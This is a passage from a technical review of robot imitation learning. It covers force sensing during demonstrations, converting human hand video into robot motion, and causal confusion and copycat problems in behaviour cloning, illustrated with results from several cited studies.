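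Twelve other people had to press one of two buttons, 1 centimeter apart, without looking. Both display settings made them faster, but controlling the 32 domes separately gave no significant gain over controlling them as two halves, in speed or in how natural the movement was. Kota and colleagues point out that a small button raised only a few domes in the full pattern, while the coarse setting enlarged it to half the display. The device could also move in only two directions, so the test does not show whether the benefit carries over to a whole hand.

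### When is it worth recording force?

Some tasks need force in the policy's actions but not in its inputs. *DexForce* tested this by training every policy on force-adjusted targets but giving some of them only camera images. Adding force readings raised success significantly in three of the six tasks. With the AirPods case, successes rose from about 1 in 30 to 17 in 30. The gain was too small to distinguish from chance for flipping a box, picking up a thin battery and turning over a block, so vision was probably enough to guide those movements. A yes-or-no contact signal did not help in any of the six tasks.

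Cameras do worst at insertion, because the plug or the gripper hides the contact. *PACE* also tested pegs in holes of different sizes. A policy that used only cameras and joint positions succeeded in 30% of trials when the hole had 3 millimeters of clearance, and in none at 0.1 millimeters. The paper's own policy, which also used touch, succeeded in 98% and 80% of trials. On Tang's robot, removing the force input from the policy lowered average success over four tasks from 34% to 23%. The robot plugged in a charger in 3 of 20 trials with the force input and 1 of 20 without it, so the force input was far from a complete solution.

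Sensors introduce their own errors. A sensor between the arm and the gripper also measures the weight of the gripper and the plug, so software has to subtract a starting value to isolate the contact force. Readings drift, and soft fingertip sensors wear from rubbing. With the constant used in *DexForce*, a drift of 1 newton systematically shifts the target by 4.5 millimeters, which is 45 times a clearance of a tenth of a millimeter.

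A less delicate signal than fingertip touch may work almost as well. When *PACE* replaced the fingertip sensor with the current in the arm's motors, its policy succeeded in 53 of 60 trials with a plug and a key, compared with 56 of 60 with the sensor. Many arms can already report motor current. Saving it along with the commanded and actual positions seems an easy decision for a team that teleoperates its robots, even if nobody has a use for the data yet, because adding it later would require repeating the demonstrations.

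The *DexForce* procedure is harder to scale because a person can comfortably guide only two robot fingers and every demonstration needs a replay. *DexForce* acknowledges that the procedure may not suit large-scale collection. For folding laundry, the robot time needed for replays might be better used for ordinary recordings.

The remedies are also hard to compare because few shared tests exist for tasks that depend on contact. The peg test comes from ManipulationNet, a benchmark that fixes the shapes and clearances so that different laboratories can repeat it. Most of the other results here come from tasks that each team designed for itself. The *PACE* policy inserted its plug in 29 of 30 trials and Tang's robot succeeded in 3 of 20, but *PACE* used a gripper and a two-pin plug, while Tang's robot used a many-fingered hand and first had to pick the charger up from a table. The difference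 in success rates is therefore very weak evidence of which team handles force better.

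## What is lost when the teacher has a different body?

A teacher who films her own hands plugging in a charger avoids many of the problems of teleoperation and kinesthetic teaching. She feels the plug, sees the socket up close and works at normal speed. But the video shows a human hand, and the robot may have only a gripper with two flat fingers. Before the robot can imitate her, someone has to decide which robot motion counts as the same as hers. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*.

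A robot can copy a person's movement in different ways, and these can conflict. Suppose a woman demonstrates how to move a plug. Her index finger is 8 centimeters long and the robot's is 12, and both are straight. If each swings 30 degrees to the side, her fingertip moves 4 centimeters sideways and the robot's moves 6. The robot therefore can't match both her joint angle and her fingertip position. It could instead ignore her fingers and reproduce the path of the plug. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that follow the hand and others that follow only the object. Following only the object lets the robot move in its own way, but the demonstration then no longer specifies how to hold or push the plug.

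Information can be lost when a person's demonstration is recorded, and again when the recording is converted for the robot. A better conversion of the same video may recover what was lost in the second step, but anything the camera never captured has to come from another source.

### From the person to the recording

Unlike a teleoperated recording, a video of bare hands contains no motor commands. It also doesn't show contact forces, and the palm and nearest fingers often hide the other fingers. The images also differ from those the robot's camera records. A camera on the teacher's head moves with her and films a human arm, while the robot's camera may sit on a stand and film a robot arm.

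Software can also misjudge how far a hand is from the camera. If it places a hand 2% too far from a camera that is 50 centimeters away, the hand is off by 1 centimeter, and a hand firmly gripping the plug can appear to hover beside it. In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) convert ordinary videos into motions for robot hands. They report that a single camera makes it hard to tell whether a hand is touching an object or passing in front of it.

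*Hand-pose tracking* recovers some of the missing information. The software estimates the 3D positions of about 20 points on each hand, along with the camera's own movement, so that a turn of the head isn't mistaken for a movement of the hand. It fills in hidden fingers with educated guesses based on patterns learned from other hands. Better sensors reduce the guessing. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 829 hours of video recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets, whose multiple calibrated cameras tracked the hand joints during recording.

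Once the software has hand positions, it can infer actions from successive frames. If the wrist is at 10 centimeters in one frame and at 12 in a later one, the action is "move 2 centimeters". For videos without reliable tracking, researchers can train one network to compress the change between two frames into a short code, and a second network to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code, called a *latent action*, stands in for the missing command. Researchers usually need some robot data to map these codes to real commands. Neither method recovers the force the hand applied.

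There is also less usable video than there appears to be. Paliwal's team took 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already filtered for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed meaningful manipulation, and 83 of those, about 4% of the 2,000, passed the remaining checks.

### From the recording to the robot

*Retargeting* converts the motion of one body into motion that another body can perform. For a robot hand, software can treat it as an optimization problem. In each frame, it looks for the joint angles $q$ that solve

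$$\min_q \; \sum_i \lVert f_i(q)-p_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\in C} d_j(q)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad q_{\min}\le q\le q_{\max}.$$

$p_i$ is the position of a human fingertip and $f_i(q)$ is the position of the matching robot fingertip. $C$ lists the fingers that should touch the object, $d_j(q)$ is the distance from finger $j$ to the object's surface, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of contact relative to copying the hand. The limits on $q$ exclude angles that the robot's joints cannot reach.

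Suppose a plug is 3 centimeters wide, but the tracker records the teacher's thumb and index finger as 3.4 centimeters apart. Copying those positions exactly would leave a gap of 2 millimeters on each side of the plug. The best compromise leaves 1 millimeter on each side with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.2 millimeters with $\lambda = 9$. Even with no gap, the fingers would only touch the plug, without the squeeze described in the previous section.

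More of a human demonstration is lost when the robot's hand is simpler. In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train two-finger grippers from human video by treating the thumb and index finger as a gripper and leaving out the other three fingers. The midpoint between the two fingertips gives the gripper's position, the knuckles give its orientation, and the distance between the fingertips determines whether it is open or closed.

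Suppose the teacher holds a round plug, 3 centimeters wide, in all five fingers and notices that the prongs don't line up with the slots. Without moving her wrist or knuckles, she slides her thumb and index finger 1 centimeter each in opposite directions, rolling the plug by about 38 degrees, and pushes it in. In the *HumanEgo* conversion, the midpoint between her thumb and index finger has not moved, the knuckles have not turned, and the hand is still closed. The gripper therefore keeps the plug at its original angle and pushes the prongs into the faceplate.

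The converted recording also hides the mistake. Because the hand can block the view of an object, the software assumes that the object stays fixed relative to the hand after the grasp, so the plug never turns in the data either. Wang's team acknowledges that turning an object within the hand breaks this assumption. Collecting more videos would not help, because the same conversion would remove the roll from them too. Tracking the plug separately could preserve the roll, and the robot could then turn the plug by rotating its wrist.

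How human motion is converted for a robot can affect performance even when the robot has a many-fingered hand. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of describing human hand motion to a policy for a robot hand with 22 joints. Policies that learned only from wrist motion did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors sometimes produced implausible finger poses. Converting the human motion into robot joint angles before training gave the most consistent results.

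### Making the person move like the robot

Another approach is to restrict the teacher. With a *handheld gripper*, the teacher performs the task using a tool like the robot's, and the tool tracks its own movement. She can no longer roll the plug between her fingers, so she turns her wrist, which the robot can copy. An exoskeleton glove can impose similar limits on several fingers if its joints move like those of the robot hand. An ordinary motion-capture glove only measures the fingers, so it improves the recording but doesn't make the movement more suitable for the robot.

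These devices reduce the correspondence problem but are less convenient than bare hands. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues note in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that such devices encumber the wearer and make it difficult to work naturally. They suit planned recording sessions better than filming someone through a normal working day.

### Finding a workable motion in simulation

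Simulating the physics can rule out motions that look right but drop the object. In one common method, a simulated robot gets a reward for keeping its hand and the object close to the human recording, and reinforcement learning finds finger movements that increase that reward.

Paliwal and colleagues use a direct search instead of reinforcement learning. Their software first reconstructs the hand and the object from the video. It then simulates many variations of the robot's commands, favors those that follow the reconstruction, and searches again with smaller variations. The resulting forces work in the simulator, but they may differ from the forces the person used.

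The researchers added three aids to the basic search. The simulator holds the object in place at the start while the robot finds a grip, because the hand in the first reconstructed frame may not be holding anything. Random pushes discourage precarious grips, such as balancing an object on the fingertips. A penalty applies when the robot fails to pick up or put down the object at the right time.

These aids raised success from 25% to 71% on 655 motions reconstructed from videos, and holding the object at the start accounted for most of the gain. On 1,352 two-handed motions from accurate motion capture, they raised success from 72% to 81%. The basic search succeeded almost three times as often with motion-capture data as with reconstructed video. This suggests errors in the first step, from person to recording, caused many of the failures, although the two sets also contained different tasks.

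All these figures come from simulation, and the standard for success was loose. A motion counted as a success if the object's average position error was below 10 centimeters and its average rotation error was below about 29 degrees, so a plug 5 centimeters from its socket could pass. The researchers also ran ten chosen motions, including whisking and hammering, on a real robot after aligning the starting positions by hand. These runs show that the method can produce motions that work on real hardware, but not how often it does.

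### When does human video help a robot policy?

Kareer and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and the robot company Physical Intelligence, tested whether a large model could work out the correspondence with less engineering. They used π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. It had already been trained on many robot recordings, a stage called *pretraining*. They then fine-tuned it on equal parts human video and robot data from the most similar task they had.

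People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated each task. Software tracked their hands, and the researchers labeled each stage of the task in text. The four main tests used 14 hours of human video in total. The human data described a hand much like a robot gripper, by changes in position and orientation, but it contained no gripper commands. The researchers found it too difficult to estimate how open a hand was while it handled an object, so the policy learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

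Each test included something that appeared in the human video but not in the robot data for that task.

| Test | New in the human video | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into cartons | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

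The figures for the spice and dresser tasks are success rates, those for the table task are scores for placing items in the correct bin, and those for the egg task are sorting accuracy. Without human video, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it ignored their color. In a fifth test, the robot had to sort tools into the compartments of a toolbox and latch the lids, a combination that only the human video showed. Adding that video raised the task score by 59 percentage points.

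The team ran between 20 and 40 trials per experiment, so the sizes of some gains are uncertain. If each dresser policy had 20 trials, successes rose from 5 to 10, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The evidence for transfer is stronger because all five tasks improved.

The researchers then repeated the four main tests with six levels of robot pretraining. At 0%, the model had learned from images and text but not from robots. The next four levels used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, recorded on the types of robot used in the tests. The last level added recordings from many other kinds of robot. At each level, they fine-tuned one policy with human video and one without.

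*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence's summary of its own work, reports that human video did not help when the model was pretrained on 0% or 25% of the pretraining data. On the dresser task, it still gave no benefit at 50% and may have hurt. Human video clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and adding data from other robots increased the gains. In egg sorting, the policy without human video stopped improving after about 60% of the pretraining data, while the policy with human video kept improving, so extra robot data about other tasks helped the model learn egg sorting from people.

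Kareer's team also examined the models' internal representations of human and robot recordings. These formed separate clusters with little pretraining and overlapped with more varied pretraining. This fits the idea that the model learns a shared description of human and robot actions, but the overlap and the better scores could both be effects of broader training.

Human video was sometimes almost as useful as recordings from the target robot. With similar amounts of data, the two gave similar results for the eggs and the dresser. For clearing the table, robot data gave 65% and human data alone gave 25%. (The 63% in the table above came from a mixture.) Recordings from a different robot arm also helped with this task, but less than recordings from the target robot, so in this test human video worked like data from another unfamiliar robot.

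The person's viewpoint also mattered in some tasks. The wrist cameras improved results for the dresser and the table, but not for the spices or the eggs.

### Learning with little or no robot data

*HumanEgo* appears to contradict the finding that human video needs robot pretraining. Its policies learned each task from 30 minutes of human video, with no robot demonstrations, and succeeded in 92.5% of trials on average. The four tasks were serving bread, unstacking cups, watering flowers and turning a crank, with 40 trials each. A standard policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation succeeded in 51.2% of trials.

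Part of that gap came from the policy design, so the researchers also trained their own design on each kind of data for the bread task. It reached 95% with human video and 65% with teleoperation. A human demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so half an hour yielded roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. The human recordings also had less idle time and more varied movements.

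The robot data was unnecessary because the engineers supplied the correspondence themselves. Their software erases the person's arm from each image, draws a gripper in its place, and calculates where each hand is relative to each object. On the flower task, the calculated positions mattered far more than the robot's appearance. A policy trained on raw human images succeeded in 7.5% of trials, and training on images of the robot itself raised this only to 32.5%. Adding the calculated positions to the raw human images raised it to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

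These shortcuts limit what the robot can learn. The system works with two-finger grippers, and its precision levels off at about 1 centimeter. It also doesn't learn how hard the person gripped. A gripper commanded to close can keep squeezing until the object stops it, which may be enough for bread or a cup but would work poorly for a delicate object.

*EgoScale* aimed at finer finger work, including separating a card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of human video. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, which used matching cameras and covered 344 similar tabletop tasks. For each final task, they usually added 100 robot demonstrations.

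More human video helped consistently. In a test that skipped the matched recordings, the average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The researchers also fitted a formula to the model's error in predicting human hand and wrist movements:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D.$$

$D$ is defined as hours of video, but 20,000 hours would give a negative error, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours, in which case each doubling of the video cuts the error by about 0.002. The fit is very close, but it is based on only five dataset sizes, and the trend cannot continue forever because the error cannot fall below zero.

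The team also tested how little robot data it could use. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, the policy folded a shirt in 88% of trials. It opened bottles in 55% of trials with one robot demonstration per bottle. Policies failed when either the large human dataset or the matched recordings were left out of training. The human pretraining also helped a different robot, with a seven-joint, three-fingered hand, but only after training that included a small amount of data from that robot.

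### Does scale close the gap?

| Study | Human video | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours for the four main tests | Large pretraining set, plus data from the most similar task |
| *HumanEgo* | 30 minutes per task | No demonstrations |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours, plus about 50 matched hours | About 4 matched hours, plus 100 demonstrations for most tasks and 1 in the smallest tests |

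The three results are compatible because each team supplied the correspondence differently. In *HumanEgo*, engineers write it into the software. The π0.5 model apparently learned much of it from varied robot recordings. *EgoScale* combines a written conversion for the fingers with a small set of matched human and robot recordings.

Scale clearly helps, but none of the three studies tested whether enough human video would be sufficient on its own, without robot data or a hand-written conversion. The experiments with π0.5 increased the amount and variety of robot data. *EgoScale* increased the amount of human video, but every policy it tested on a robot had also learned from at least one robot demonstration.

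More human video can show new kitchens, new objects or a new rule for sorting eggs, but it cannot restore a plug's roll once the conversion has discarded it, or supply a force that no camera recorded. In both studies that used robot data, that data supplied part of what was missing. The clearest example is π0.5, where every gripper command came from robots.

The amount of robot data needed may be small. The 4 hours of matched recordings in *EgoScale* equal about 0.02% of its human dataset, yet policies trained without them failed when they had only one robot demonstration of the task. A team with little robot time should probably spend it on gripping and contact, and use human video to cover a variety of kitchens.

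## What if the record does not show what the teacher was responding to?

Suppose the teacher in the charger lesson waits for a small light on the power strip to turn green before pushing the plug in. If the camera films the light, the recording contains the cause of the push but doesn't mark it as the cause. If the teacher also steadies the strip with the robot's other gripper before every push, a policy that pushes whenever that gripper is in place would fit the recordings just as well. If the light is outside the picture, the recording doesn't contain the cause, and the policy needs another source of information.

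### When the cause is on camera but unmarked

The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a hypothetical pair of networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network with the full image has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off because nothing has pressed the brake.

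Extra inputs can make a policy worse. In the recordings, the brake light is an easy way to predict braking because the driver's own actions control it. Once the policy drives, its actions control the light, so the light no longer predicts when the driver would brake.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used software demonstrations of five simple control problems: driving a weak car up a hill, moving a simulated one-legged robot, and playing three Atari games. One set of policies received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number printed on the screen. A second set had the same networks and demonstrations but not the extra input. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra input approached the demonstrator's performance. The policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong,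 the policies with the extra input predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse.

The researchers found the same pattern in earlier results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy also received the car's past positions.

| | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
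| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

A developer who chose between these policies by their prediction error would pick the one that crashed more.

These experiments used small networks, but much larger models make similar mistakes. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which robots pack a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one first. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries, because in training a single remaining burger had meant the first step was done.

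As with turning the power strip around, a few recordings that begin with one burger should help more than another thousand that begin with two, because they separate the number of burgers from the progress of the order.

*CofactVLA* (2026) reports that robot models often ignore their instructions and respond instead to cues such as a prominent object or a familiar layout. Its method processes each scene both with and without the instruction, which helps identify and suppress these shortcuts. The paper reports that this raised real robots' success rate in unfamiliar situations by 52.3 percentage points.

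### The copycat problem

A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so developers often give a policy several recent frames. Those frames also show what the driver just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a policy learns to repeat the driver's last action.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes at a red light for the first 400 and accelerates for the remaining 600. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green, so it is about 99.9% accurate. On the road, it starts by braking and never accelerates, even after the light turns green.

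The researchers looked for this behavior in six simulated robots. They gave the policies only the robots' joint positions, not their speeds. Two consecutive frames would reveal the speed, but also much of the previous action. The table gives the average reward in each task, where higher is better.

| Simulated robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with copycat fix | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
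| Four-legged "ant" | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Two-legged walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| One-legged hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reaching arm | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

The second frame helped in five of the six tasks, so removing history would not be a good general solution. But the two-frame policies still fell well short of the demonstrator, and they repeated their own actions. When the researchers trained another network to predict each action from the previous nine, its error on the hopper task was about eight times smaller for the policy's actions than for the demonstrator's. Some half-cheetah policies never started moving.

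The fix in the fourth column uses a second network as an opponent. The policy first compresses the two frames into a set of features, and the opponent is trained to predict the previous action from them. Training rewards the policy for features that make this prediction difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs to predict the next one, because the two are usually similar. The opponent therefore also receives the next action, so the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide.

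This method needs no new demonstrations and no practice on the robot. It more than doubled the walker's reward and more than tripled the hopper's, though it hardly helped the humanoid. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the inputs were images, which is a serious limitation because most current robot policies rely on cameras.

### Testing which inputs matter

The copycat fix works only if developers already know which cue is misleading. De Haan and colleagues tried to find the cue automatically. They trained one network that could act with any combination of its inputs switched off, then tested which combinations worked.

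With 30 inputs there are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion, so the method tested only a sample of them and estimated how much each input helped or hurt. In one version, the policy performed the task and received a total score at the end. In the other, an expert said what to do in situations where the policy's action varied most from one combination to another.

The method used the score to find the right inputs for the hill-climbing car and the hopper within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. Asking the expert helped with the car and the hopper but not with the Atari games.

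Both versions need more than recordings. The first needs a score for the task, and people often use demonstrations to avoid writing one. The inputs must also be separate, so that removing the brake light doesn't also remove the pedestrian. Software first had to split the Atari images into such inputs, which is much harder to do with images of a real street.

### When the teacher knows more than the learner

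The operators in Xu and colleagues' weight-sorting test knew how heavy each object was, but the robot could infer the weight only from the gap between commanded and actual positions. Many recordings contain no evidence of what the teacher knew.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the consequences with an example of two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Out of 1,000 recordings, about 500 show the expert opening box 1 and about 500 show the expert opening box 2, and all of them show a prize.

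A model trained on these recordings can predict the expert correctly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened and predicts with certainty that the box the expert opens will contain a prize.

Now suppose that the model has to choose, and that it picks box 1 at random. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the model opens. If the model treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it calculates

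$$P(\text{prize} \mid a=1) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta \mid a=1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1.$$

The mistake is applying $P(\theta=1 \mid a=1)=1$ to the model's own choice. When the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, because the expert chose the box based on the prize's location. The model chose without that information, so its chance of success is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call the model's false certainty a *self-delusion*.

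The calculation above *conditions* on the action, meaning that it considers only the recorded cases in which the expert opened box 1. The model should instead *intervene*, which means calculating what would happen if someone opened box 1 regardless of where the prize was. The notation for this is $do(a=1)$. Since the choice now reveals nothing about the location, both locations keep their original probability:

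$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The false certainty can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time. After choosing box 1, a deluded model puts the odds of a prize there at 9 to 1. The box then makes a noise that is four times as likely if it holds a frog as if it holds a prize. The odds fall to 9 to 4, a 69% chance of a prize, so the model still opens the box. A model that treated its choice as an intervention would have started at even odds, ended at 1 to 4, or 20%, and switched boxes.

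More recordings would not correct the error, because in every one the expert's choice would match what the expert knew. The recordings also can't show which calculation to use, because that depends on whether the prize's location affected the choice or the choice affected the location. If an assistant always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the recordings would look the same, but the model's prediction of a prize would be correct.

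### Learning from the consequences

A model can correct its forecasts by acting and recording the results. If it opens 1,000 boxes at random, about 500 will contain frogs, and training on those attempts teaches it that its choices don't guarantee a prize. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes these mistaken forecasts in the limit. Their example is a stock trader who always profits by using private information. A model that copies the trader without that information expects a profit whether it buys or sells.

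Language models can make the same mistake with their own text. In an example from the same paper, a model guesses that a paper's author is named Maxwell, then treats the name as a fact because it is now in the text. Douglas and colleagues suggest that RLHF helps with such errors because it trains a model on its own answers.

The hidden factor can also be the recorded player's skill. In a card game from the paper, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, they win a quarter of the games that they open with a diamond and half of those that they open with a heart. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore begin with a heart, and a model that imitates those games opens with a diamond only a third of the time. The model would do better to open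 with a diamond every time, because it would then play two more and win. If it retrains repeatedly on its own winning games, the share of opening diamonds rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

Another option is to ask the expert about situations the learner has reached. In *DAgger*, a standard method for this, the learner acts and the expert says what the correct action would have been. In the box example, the new data would include frogs and the expert's advice to open the other box. In the copycat tests, 1,000 such queries raised the walker's reward to 2,170, compared with 1,296 for the fix that used only the original demonstrations. But the expert has to be available during training, and some situations are too dangerous to create just to ask a question.

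With either method, the learner still doesn't know where the prize is when a new game starts, so its first choice is right half the time. But it can learn to try the other box after finding a frog.

### Using the past to infer what the teacher knew

Sometimes the earlier part of a recording hints at what the teacher was responding to. If an operator was told to drive at a certain speed, the last few seconds of driving show roughly what that speed was. This is a good reason to give the policy some history, but history also exposes it to the copycat problem and to disturbances the teacher never intended.

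*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what the expert knew from noise that nobody knew about. In its airline pricing example, staff set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, and changing operating costs then alter the final price. A learner should try to infer the season but shouldn't imitate the random changes in cost.

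Their solution borrows the *instrumental variable* from economics. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) also explains this method with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a model that doesn't account for holidays may predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs change prices without changing how many people want to travel, so comparing sales when fuel costs are high and low shows how prices affect sales.

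For imitation, the earlier part of the recording serves as the instrument. Suppose a drone pilot always intends to give a command equal to the drone's distance from its route. That distance is the sum of an old drift, which appears in the earlier part, and a new gust of wind. The gust also changes the recorded command by the same amount. The four combinations of drift and gust are equally likely.

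| Old drift | New gust | Distance from route | Recorded command |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Behavior cloning is trained on a command of 3 at a distance of 2, so it learns to steer one and a half times as hard as the pilot intended. Grouping the rows by old drift cancels out the gusts. The average distance and average command are both 1 when the drift is +1, and both −1 when it is −1. The command therefore changes by one unit for each unit of distance, which is the pilot's actual rule.

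Shao and colleagues apply the same idea to longer recordings by looking for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_t$ is the history up to the present, and $h_{t-k}$ is the history that ends $k$ steps earlier. Given only the older history, the policy's average action must match the average recorded action. In practice, one model learns to generate likely recent histories from the older history, and the policy then learns from the generated histories.

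The method makes strong assumptions. The noise must be independent of the noise $k$ steps earlier, and it must add to the action instead of changing it in a more complicated way. Developers also need to know $k$ or an upper limit for it, which they usually can't check from the data. If $k$ is large, the older history contains little information about the present and the instrument becomes weak.

Under these assumptions, the researchers prove a limit on how much worse the learner can be than the expert:

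$$\text{performance gap} \le T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error in matching the averages, $\nu$ grows as the instrument weakens, $c$ measures sensitivity to noise, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. More demonstrations can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

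In the tests, each method learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. The instrument-based method did best in a simulated ticket market and with three simulated robots whose target speeds only the expert knew. In the ticket market, behavior cloning did little better than random choices, with or without history. But as $k$ rose to 20, the instrument-based method lost almost all its advantage over one that ignored the expert's private knowledge. The researchers built the noise into these simulations themselves, so the results don't show how often real demonstrations meet the assumptions.

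### Removing a misleading sensor

If developers know how the hidden factors affect each measurement, they can work out which inputs to exclude. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested this in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrator knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. During the demonstrations, the compass reading helped predict the demonstrator's turns. When the wind changed, a policy that relied on the compass steered the robot into walls.

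A causal diagram shows that the compass doesn't influence the robot's movements or the demonstrator's choices, so the researchers removed the compass and kept the robot's position, joint angles and speeds. They also tested a simulated humanoid disturbed by earthquakes, with a misleading vibration sensor in place of the compass. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

| Maze | Demonstrator | Cloning with misleading sensor | Cloning without it | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
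|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, leave out the misleading sensor. They also practice in the maze and learn to return to behavior like the demonstrator's. Simple cloning can't do this, so its small errors accumulate on longer routes. We can learn little about any of the methods from the large humanoid maze, because even the demonstrator usually failed there.

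The evidence for removing the compass is very strong in this simulation, but testing under the original wind conditions could not have revealed the problem. Policies that used the misleading compass did about as well during training as those that didn't, and sometimes better. The approach also depends on an accurate causal diagram. Developers can write one for a simulator from its program, but in a kitchen they may not know that a sensor is unreliable or that the teacher was watching a light.

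### Recording where the teacher looked

People often look at something before they respond to it, so their eye and head movements can help identify what caused an action. Several research teams have begun recording these movements during teleoperation.

In *GazeAct* (2026), operators watch the robot's camera feed on a screen while an eye tracker records where they look. Software finds the same spot in the robot's other camera images, and training steers the policy's attention toward that spot. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) uses an eye tracker inside a VR headset and draws a crosshair on the training images where the operator was looking. When the robot works alone, software predicts where the crosshair should go. Neither system needs an eye tracker after training.

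The experiments in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) support the idea. The researchers recorded people's eye movements as they watched videos of simulated robots, and used the recordings to improve a model that predicts gaze. On a set of simulated tasks, policies trained with guidance from this model consistently did better than a policy trained without it. However, the people were watching robots instead of controlling them, so their eye movements may differ from an operator's.

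Gaze data is most useful when the image already shows what the teacher was responding to. It could direct a policy to the green light on the power strip instead of the second gripper, but it can't show the policy a light that no camera filmed. It also doesn't prove what caused an action, since a driver may glance at the brake light after braking.

Head movement can also bring the missing object into view. In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a robot with a third arm that carries a camera and follows the operator's headset. If the operator leans over to look inside a backpack, the camera moves with them, and the robot records both the movement and the new view.

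The researchers trained their policy on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot data, including people's head movements. They then added 150 robot demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as taking a bottle from a backpack or an object from a closed drawer. The policy succeeded in 70% of 100 trials, compared with 30% for a standard version of π0.5 trained on the same robot demonstrations.

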